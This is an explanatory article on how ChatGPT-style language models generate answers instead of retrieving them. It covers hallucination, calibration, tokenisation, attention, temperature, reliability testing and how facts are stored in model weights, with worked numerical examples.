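# How ChatGPT-style systems generate answers instead of looking them up, and what this means for accuracy

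## Generating an answer and looking one up

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots run on large language models, programs that take in text and write more of it, one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. To choose each token, a model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has fixed before anyone types a question. A search engine instead finds existing documents and points the user to them.

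An answer generated from a model's weights and an answer looked up on a page go wrong in different ways, and the user has different things to check. The two are easy to confuse because both start with a question typed into a box, many chatbots now search the web, and search engines have begun to write answers.

### One question, three systems

Adam Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" has one right answer, which is on the public web, though probably few people have had reason to repeat it.

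When someone searches Google for the title of Kalai's thesis, the software searches an index that the company has already built. As Google explains in its guide to the search engine, programs called crawlers download pages from across the web, and the company analyses their text and stores it in the index, a large database spread over thousands of computers. The software finds matching pages, ranks them by relevance and gives the user a list of links. One possible result is the thesis itself, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, with a title page dated 16 May 2001 and the Carnegie Mellon report number CMU-CS-01-132. Another is a catalogue entry on Microsoft's website with the same report number and abstract but a different title, *Better Computers for Better People*. The user still has to judge which title is right, but that isn't hard here, since anyone can open both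 pages and a thesis's own title page is better evidence than a catalogue entry.

A chatbot answering from memory has only its weights and the words of the question to go on, a condition researchers call "closed-book". For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put the dissertation question to three chatbots in May 2025, none of which searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the date as 2002, at Carnegie Mellon. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama model gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007.

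All three titles are wrong, but some details are close. ChatGPT's answer had the right university, missed the year by one, and correctly named online algorithms as the subject. Kalai also had a connection to MIT, since he wrote in the acknowledgements that he was moving there the following year, though this may be chance because MIT is a fair guess for any computer scientist. The user gets a specific, well-formed title with no document behind it, and has to look up the thesis to check it, which is the work the chatbot seemed to have saved. Asking again may not help. OpenAI reports in its blog post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the dissertation, all of them wrong. Newer models have since replaced those in the May 2025 trial, so the example shows how such errors arise but not how often current models make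 them.

The third system searches first and then writes. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a 2026 OpenAI help page, explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to a search provider. It may send narrower queries after the first results come in. A question about new cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8, for instance, might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The model then writes its reply using the retrieved text as input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The reply may include citations that the user can open.

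Links make answers easier to check, but the sentence beside the link is still generated text. OpenAI warns that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source. In the dissertation case, a chatbot that retrieved only the catalogue entry could give the wrong title with a working link that supports it. Users also cannot assume that a search took place. ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, but a question about a thesis from 2001 hardly would.

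Google has moved towards the same design by adding generated answers to its search engine, in features called AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google tells website owners that these answers draw on pages retrieved from its ordinary search index and include links. A results page can therefore show a generated answer above a list of documents. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes a case from February 2025 in which an AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

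Judging the accuracy of such systems requires working out how many errors come from generating text at all, how many from knowledge the weights lack, and how many from knowledge the weights hold but a given question fails to bring out. It also requires measuring how many errors remain once the system consults sources. These causes look alike from outside. The wrong dissertation titles cannot by themselves show which cause was responsible, because a made-up title reads the same whether the model never learned the right one in training or learned it and wrote something else.

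### How OpenAI describes the making of a model

OpenAI explains where the weights come from in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, which it updated in April 2025 and expanded in 2026. It lists three sources of training data: public internet pages, material from partner companies, and material that users, hired trainers and researchers provide or generate. The 2026 version adds that OpenAI increasingly uses synthetic data, meaning training material that its own models help to write.

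The first long stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. OpenAI gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's completions are close to random at first, but they improve as training on millions of sentences gradually adjusts its weights. Even then, several endings are reasonable ("right", "around", "back"), so OpenAI says some randomness is inherent in how a model responds. The same question can get different answers at different times, as the dissertation question did.

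Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In an October 2024 explainer, OpenAI says the base model can solve problems but is not yet user-friendly and may produce inappropriate content. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People give feedback on its output, and reinforcement learning, a technique that rewards some outputs over others, adjusts the weights again so that the model follows instructions, avoids harmful content and gets more facts right.

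After training, the model's weights don't change as it writes. The context does change from one conversation to the next. It consists of all the text the model can read as it writes: its instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved passages, and the part of the reply already written. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the large body of text used in training. A correction typed into the chat changes the context but not the weights.

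Developers measure both context and output in tokens. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters in English, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Capitalization and spacing can change how text is divided, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can each be a different token. Some models also generate intermediate reasoning tokens, often called thinking, which the user does not see as part of the answer.

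OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on". Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called weights, to reflect patterns in the text. OpenAI compares this to a teacher who, after long study, can explain a subject without reproducing the books.

This is a company's description of its own product, on a page that also defends its handling of personal data, and OpenAI's other statements qualify it. The 2024 explainer says that models "may occasionally repeat widely quoted content", and the 2026 page mentions removing duplicate material from the training data to reduce the risk of repetition. The statement does not settle whether the weights hold some passages word for word, which is an empirical question. Either way, the model contains no file of documents against which it could check the accuracy of its answer, and the same calculation produces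 both correct and invented titles.

### False against the text, false against the world

People usually call an invented title a "hallucination". OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition is enough for everyday purposes, but it doesn't specify whether the statement contradicts the text in the model's context or facts about the world.

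Before ChatGPT existed, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguished two kinds of hallucination in tasks such as summarising an article, where there is always a source to compare with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a claim the source can neither confirm nor refute. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, a summary states that China had started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article did not mention. By this definition, an extrinsic hallucination can be true.

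The scheme fits chatbots badly, because a person who asks for a dissertation title supplies no article to check the answer against. Later work revised it in different ways. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, preferred new terms: a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, and a factuality hallucination gets facts about the world wrong. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, keeps the older names but measures the extrinsic kind against the training data. By that definition, a model is not hallucinating when it repeats a statement from its training data that was correct at the time but is now out of date. Kalai and colleagues count a contradiction of either the training data or external reality as extrinsic. Because definitions differ, two studies can report hallucination rates for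 the same model but count different things.

The dissertation titles contradict facts about the world, but a chatbot's answer can also contradict the text of the question. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other companies' chatbots gave answers as high as 6 and 7. Missing knowledge about the world doesn't explain this error, and a chatbot shouldn't need a web search to avoid it.

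Faithfulness to a source and truth are separate tests, and a statement can pass one while failing the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) counts it as an intrinsic hallucination when a model departs from a mistaken text to give the true fact, because the model's job was to stay with the text. In the bee example, the answer followed its source but was false. A user who opens a citation and finds the claim there has therefore confirmed that the answer is faithful to the page, but needs a second check to find out whether the page is right.

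### Declining to answer, and knowing how sure to be

A chatbot can abstain instead of producing a title. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query, whether with "I don't know" or in other words. The definition includes partial abstentions, such as a reply that disclaims any answer and then offers a guess. It also includes refusals on grounds of harm, which don't depend on whether the model could have answered correctly. For factual questions, OpenAI sorts replies into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and considers an error worse than an abstention.

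A language model may guess even when it is allowed not to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some measure of confidence that goes up and down with its chance of being right. The term for this match is calibration, and it comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't wrong, because it left room for a dry day. Only a long run of such days can test it: rain should fall on about 80% of them. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, reproduce a table from 1920 that did this for 123 forecasts. On the 15 occasions when the stated chance was between 40% and 49%, rain came 8 times, or 53%, so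 those forecasts ran slightly low. Written as a formula, with *s* for the stated probability, the requirement is

P(rain | forecast = *s*) = *s*, for every value of *s*.

Just as it should rain on 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, 80% of the answers a chatbot gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where rain falls every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it does rain on half of the days marked 50%, but only the former is any use for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better, and it splits exactly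 into two parts:

Brier score = refinement + calibration error.

Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that got the same forecast. A perfect forecaster scores 0 on every measure. One who always says 50% has no calibration error but is off by 0.5 each day, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from giving wet and dry days the same forecast. Foster and Hart add a third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities, so the calibration error and the Brier score are both 0.0625. Someone planning a picnic would do better with this miscalibrated forecaster than with the calibrated one who always says 50%.

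A language model can likewise be well calibrated and know very little. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can correctly reply that it doesn't know. A model that has learned some Māori has a harder task, because it has to determine how confident to be in its answer.

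## How a reply is produced token by token

A chatbot runs the same calculation once for every token of its reply, whether the thesis title it produces is correct or invented. Nearly all chatbots do this calculation with a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer is in effect one very long formula. It takes in tokens as numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights in a fixed order, and outputs a score for every possible next token.

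OpenAI does not publish the sizes of the models behind ChatGPT, but in August 2025 it released two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their dimensions. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is well behind the best models of late 2026 but is still a fair guide to how ChatGPT's models work. It builds on the architectures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it had post-training similar to that of o3, which was then available in ChatGPT.

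### Text into numbers

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens. The gpt-oss tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and the example probably takes five of them.

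The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes the same idea for speech recognition, where numbering every word in the dictionary turns a sentence into a sequence of numbers, and the task is to find a good map from one set of numbers to another. The model never receives the letters, which is one reason chatbots have miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

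A token's number is only a label, so the model uses it to find a row in a large table of weights. In gpt-oss-120b, each row is a vector, meaning a list of numbers, with 2,880 entries. The table has 201,088 rows, which makes about 579 million weights. Training sets all of them, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors.

In a chat, the model receives all the messages as one long sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and whether it came from the developer, the user or the model.

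### Attention

The row for "is" is the same in every sentence that contains the word. Before the model can predict a city, the vector at that position has to take in something from "capital" and "Australia". Attention is the step that moves information from one position to another. The model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights, which gives three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. It then calculates

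Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

- Q holds the queries, one row per token; a query represents the kind of token that would be relevant at that position.
- K holds the keys; a key represents what a token offers as a match.
- The raised T turns the table of keys on its side, so that multiplying Q by it gives one number for every pair of tokens, and a higher number means a closer match.
- d is the length of a query or key, which is 64 in gpt-oss-120b. Dividing by its square root, 8, stops the matches from growing so large that one token takes nearly all the weight.
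- Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total.
- V holds the values, the content each token passes on, and the last multiplication blends them according to the shares.

For example, the query for "is" might have match scores of 24 with "Australia", 16 with "capital", 8 with "is" itself, and 0 with "The" and "of". Dividing by 8 gives 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax turns these into shares of about 62%, 23%, 8%, 3% and 3%, so most of what the position receives comes from "Australia" and "capital".

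Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The formula alone ignores word order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. The gpt-oss models address this by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that a match also reflects how far apart two tokens are.

One such calculation could track only one kind of relation at a time, so each layer of gpt-oss-120b runs 64 of them, called heads, in parallel. The heads reach back only 128 tokens in half of the layers and cover the whole context in the other half, up to 131,072 tokens, or roughly 98,000 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb. OpenAI also added a learned term to the total by which softmax divides, so the shares can add up to less than 1 and a head can leave out every token when none is relevant.

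### Feed-forward layers

The model adds the result of attention to the existing vector and passes the sum to a feed-forward layer, which handles each position separately. In its simplest form, this layer multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a function whose graph is not a straight line, and multiplies the result by another table to get back to 2,880 numbers. That function is essential because without it, any number of these multiplications would be equivalent to a single one.

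With *x* for the vector at one position, a full layer does this:

*x* ← *x* + Attention(norm(*x*))

*x* ← *x* + FeedForward(norm(*x*))

Here "norm" rescales the vector to keep its numbers within a workable range. Both steps add to *x* rather than replace it, so whatever an early layer puts into the vector remains available to later ones. The model card lists 36 layers for gpt-oss-120b.

The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 128 blocks called experts. For every token, a small component called a router scores all 128. The four with the highest scores run, and the model blends their outputs using a softmax over those four scores. Training determines what each expert does, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

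These blocks hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, while attention has less than one billion. Researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to feed-forward layers. Since only four experts in each layer run, a pass for one token uses about 5.1 billion parameters, or 4% of the total.

### From scores to a token

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, which began as the row for "is", and multiplies it by another table of 201,088 × 2,880 weights. This produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, including "Canberra", "banana", a closing bracket and fragments of Korean words.

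Assume that only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 5.0 for "Canberra", 3.5 for "Sydney" and 2.0 for "Melbourne". Softmax turns them into probabilities, this time with a setting called temperature:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

*zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability, *T* is the temperature, exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and Σⱼ means the sum over all the tokens. At temperature 1, the three scores become 148.4, 33.1 and 7.4, which add up to 188.9. Dividing each by that total gives "Canberra" 79%, "Sydney" 18% and "Melbourne" 4%. These add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

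| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5.0 | 95% | 79% | 59% |
| Sydney | 3.5 | 5% | 18% | 28% |
| Melbourne | 2.0 | 0.2% | 4% | 13% |

The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. A lead of 1.5 makes "Canberra" about 4.5 times as likely as "Sydney" at temperature 1 and about 20 times as likely at 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the highest-scoring token, while raising it gives the others a larger combined share. The tokens' ranking stays the same at any temperature above zero.

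The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Many systems first discard the least likely tokens, since a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens includes a great many with very small probabilities. If unsuitable tokens had a combined probability of 1% at each step, a reply of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

### The loop

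The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again. If that token is "Canberra", the next pass starts from "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and scores every possible next token, perhaps giving a full stop the highest score and a comma a slightly lower one. Software normally saves the keys and values from earlier passes to avoid recalculating them, which makes the loop faster without changing the scores. The reply ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of a message, or when the reply reaches a length limit.

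A long reply takes many passes, and the thinking before it can take far more. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI found that the smaller gpt-oss-20b generated over 20,000 tokens of thinking per problem on average. The model ran a full pass to produce each token, which then became part of the context for the next.

In symbols, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

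P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

From the second factor on, the model's earlier tokens appear beside the prompt, and the same attention step processes both. The basic loop cannot delete a token. Suppose the draw had given "Sydney", as it would about 18% of the time at temperature 1. The next pass starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney". In most writing, a sentence that names a city goes on to say something about that city, so a remark about the harbour will probably score well. The reply would then follow the wrong answer with a fluent and perhaps quite accurate description of Sydney.

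The model can still write a correction, since "no, Canberra" is made of ordinary tokens that are scored like any others. Models that think first often correct themselves before the answer begins. Without a correction, an early token can rule out the right answer. ChatGPT's invented title for Adam Kalai's dissertation began with "Boosting", but the real title begins with "Probabilistic", so after the first word ChatGPT could at best produce a convincing wrong title.

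### Where the scores come from

Every number in the calculation comes from the weights or from the text in the context. The model doesn't check "The capital of Australia is Canberra" against a map, an encyclopedia or any other record of what is true. "Canberra" scores higher than "Sydney" because training adjusted the weights on text in which people mostly name Canberra. If most of that text had named Sydney, the same calculation would score "Sydney" higher.

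The weights also don't update when facts change. The training data for gpt-oss-120b ends in June 2024, so the scores would be the same if Australia had moved its capital in July 2024. The model is far too small to hold all of its training text. OpenAI trained it on trillions of tokens, and even one trillion, at about four characters each, would fill roughly 4 terabytes, around sixty times the size of the 60.8-gibibyte downloadable file.

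Tools can give the model new information, but it still generates its reply one token at a time. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to write browser commands, which separate software carries out. The model then continues generating tokens with the retrieved text added to its context.

The 79% for "Canberra" is therefore the probability of writing that token next, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. The two can differ simply because the same answer can be worded in different ways. If the scores instead gave "Sydney" 40%, "Canberra" 35% and "the" 25%, and "the" always led to "the city of Canberra", then "Sydney" would be the most likely next token, but 60% of the answers would name Canberra.

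### Why answers vary, and what temperature 0 changes

A user who asks the original question ten times at temperature 1 has about a 9% chance of getting "Canberra" every time (0.79 to the tenth power). At temperature 0.5, the chance rises to about 60%. The weights and scores are the same in each run, so all of the variation comes from the draw.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw. The formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The original example then gives "Canberra" every time. If the two leading scores were swapped, it would give "Sydney" every time, whereas at temperature 1 the right answer would still appear in 18% of replies. A user who repeats a question as a check could get the same false answer ten times and take the agreement as confirmation. In the example where "the" led to "the city of Canberra", temperature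 0 would even produce the less likely answer, because the software compares single tokens, not whole replies.

Scale Labs ran models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at temperature 0 wherever the setting was available. At the exam's launch, every model scored below 10%, and the models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy. Random sampling clearly didn't cause those early failures, though models have improved a great deal since.

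Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies in practice. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A chatbot's servers process many people's requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's scores can therefore shift very slightly with the amount of other traffic.

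A tiny shift won't close a gap of 1.5 between "Canberra" and "Sydney", but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost level, and a reply of several hundred tokens has many points where that could happen. In models with experts, a small change in the router's scores can also swap the fourth-ranked expert for the fifth, which changes the output by more than the original rounding did. After the first different token, the two replies have different contexts and may have little in common by the end.

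Requests that look identical on the screen may also contain different text, because a chatbot service can add the date, notes from earlier conversations or revised instructions. The company may have replaced the model since the last attempt. Some services don't let users set the temperature.

Wording also matters, because a rephrased question is a different sequence of tokens and leads to different scores for the next token. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measured this effect on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in law. The paper attributes much of the drop to the original questions having appeared in the training data, which is plausible because accuracy fell most in the subjects where the paper found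 the most overlap with that data. Whether or not this explanation is right, a model's success with one phrasing is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

### Easy questions, asked many times

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to measure how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. Unlike most tests of language models, it doesn't ask each question only once or count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

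The researchers collected elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media after new models came out, used them to decide which basic skills to test, and then wrote new questions. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because the questions were chosen to target known weak spots, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions.

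The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. To pass a family, a model must attempt each question four times and get all sixteen answers right, without searching the web or running code. A model can fail because it answers the same question differently on another attempt or because the question has changed, so the exam tests both kinds of variation together.

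Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and passed 100% of families on a lenient measure that counts success in any of four attempts. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The difference between the lenient and strict scores, which Kelly and colleagues call the Family Reliability Gap, ran from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least.

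The model that scored 92.4% was Openai's GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of questions right on a single attempt. Faisal also gives strict scores of 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model tested. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, takes the top score to mean that the best model gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong, but that is the failure rate for families, and one wrong answer in sixteen is enough to fail a family. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate for single answers was about one in 45.

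The two scores together show that the model's errors must cluster in a small number of families, while it answers most of the others correctly every time. If every answer had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, the model would get sixteen in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it did so 92.4% of the time. This fits the way sampling works, because repeated draws rarely miss the right answer when it is much more probable than the alternatives, but often miss it when it is only slightly more probable or a wrong answer is more probable.

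The clustering affects how far these scores can be extrapolated. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single attempts can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors were independent, a model would fail most 17-step tasks at 96% accuracy and most 35-step tasks at 98%. But the model will do better than this on a real task that avoids its weak spots entirely, and much worse on one that depends on a weak spot at every step.

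People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, four human raters tried each original question, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three of them got it right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The comparable figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 97.8%, because the 92.4% score requires sixteen correct answers in a row. By that comparison the best model did better than the raters, although they saw only the original questions and it also answered the variants.

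Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and found that extra thinking helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Nearly all of these questions include the information the model needs, in either the text or the picture. When asked for the capital of Australia, however, the model has to rely on whatever in its weights makes "Canberra" more likely than "Sydney".

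## How facts are stored in the weights and recalled

Facts get into the weights as a by-product of predicting text. During pretraining, the model reads real text and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

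Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. Suppose the text contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a half-trained model assigns 79% to "Sydney" and 18% to "Canberra". Using natural logarithms, the loss on "Canberra" is −log 0.18, or about 1.7. If the percentages were swapped, the loss would be about 0.24.

The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. At the output, the push on each token's score equals the gap between the token's probability and what it should have been. Here the push is 0.82 upwards for "Canberra" and 0.79 downwards for "Sydney". The push gets smaller as the model improves, and one sentence changes the weights very little, so a fact usually has to appear in the training text many times before the model learns it.

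This procedure doesn't label any sentence as a fact. In "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996", a sentence about an invented person, knowing English is enough to make a month likely after "born on", but only weights that connect this name to this date can make the right month likely. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) trains models to fetch facts from a database and leaves the fetched tokens out of the loss, which reduces the pressure to store those facts in the weights.

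### Feed-forward layers as memories

A feed-forward layer passes each vector through two tables of weights in turn. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote this as a sum:

FF(*x*) = Σᵢ f(*x* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*

The vector at the current position is *x*. Each *kᵢ* is a row of the first table, called a key, and *x* · *kᵢ* measures how well that key matches *x*. The function f sets negative matches to zero. Each *vᵢ* is a row of the second table, called a value, and the layer adds each value to the output in proportion to its key's match. Attention also has keys and values, but it calculates them from the text in the context, whereas the keys and values here are weights and stay the same for every text.

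To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", while one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. In general, keys in lower layers responded to wording and keys in upper layers responded to subject matter.

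The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value ranked highest matched the next token in its key's best-matching passage up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times the rate expected by chance (0.0004%), but most values still could not be interpreted this directly. A typical passage also activated hundreds of pairs in every layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. "Memory" is therefore a loose description, because there is no single entry for Canberra that one could read.

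### From a question to an answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models recall facts: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The researchers used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They then disabled parts of the calculation and measured how much this impaired recall. They describe recall in three steps.

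1. In the early layers, the model enriches the vector at the last token of the subject. By layer 40 of GPT-2's 48, the vector for "Iron Man" pointed to tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off early feed-forward layers cut the share of such related tokens by about 88%, against less than 30% for attention.
2. Attention passes the relation ("is owned by") to the last position in the prompt. Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
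3. In later layers, attention at the last position extracts the matching attribute ("Apple") from the subject's vector. Blocking that lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The last step, extraction, picks the answer out of many candidates. Before it, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector pointed to. In 68% of prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention update. The attention heads also seem to store some facts themselves, since in 30% of GPT-2's extractions a head's own weights linked the subject to the answer.

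Later work supports the outline but makes it much harder to say where a fact is located. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested two newer models with 8 billion parameters each. They gave the model "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, in selected layers, replaced the vectors for Merkel with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it hadn't needed those layers. For most facts, the models finished the necessary processing of the subject by the early-to-middle layers, as older models did. But this processing took several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts could also be recalled through at least one other set of layers. This may explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where tests locate it.

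The relative importance of feed-forward layers and attention in recall also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the familiar pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in models based on the Chinese Qwen family the earliest attention layers mattered more. One of their tests did not show this, and they switched to a cruder one that turned the layers off completely, so I would not rely on the exact split.

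 Removing the feed-forward layers altogether doesn't stop a small model from storing facts either, as experiments on storage capacity have shown.

An earlier and stronger idea was that particular "knowledge neurons" hold particular facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the method for finding such neurons to points of grammar, such as "this book" versus "these books". In BERT, an older language model, the neurons for grammar were mostly in the top layers, like those for facts. The idea that value vectors can be interpreted has held up better. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found them almost as easy to interpret as the features produced by a popular tool, which trains a second network to separate a model's internal signals into readable parts.

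The model usually produces an answer by adding up several contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found attention heads that respond to the relation and largely ignore the subject. Given "The capital of Australia is", such a head would raise the scores of many capitals, whatever the country. Other parts of the model raise the scores of words associated with Australia, and "Canberra" gains from both. This helps explain why wrong answers are so often of the right type. However, the paper's early results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found that contributions add up in a similar way for facts that change over time. A date in the prompt affects the answer partly through the subject's vector and partly by a direct route to the last position, and both routes contribute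 for most questions.

### How much fits in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold by training small models on facts about invented people. Because they generated the facts at random, they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. For example, picking one university from a list of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Each person's six attributes (gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer) total 47.6 bits.

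They then calculated how much a model had learned from its cross-entropy loss, counting only the tokens that carry the facts. A model that gives the right university a probability of 50% is one bit short, so it has stored 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. They added up the stored bits for everyone in the data and divided by the number of parameters, which gave about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model shapes and data.

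For a model of 117 billion parameters, about the size of gpt-oss-120b, the calculation is

117 billion × 2 bits = 234 billion bits ≈ 29 gigabytes.

That would be enough to store the six attributes of nearly five billion invented people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold. By this estimate, the larger model could hold more than sixteen times that amount.

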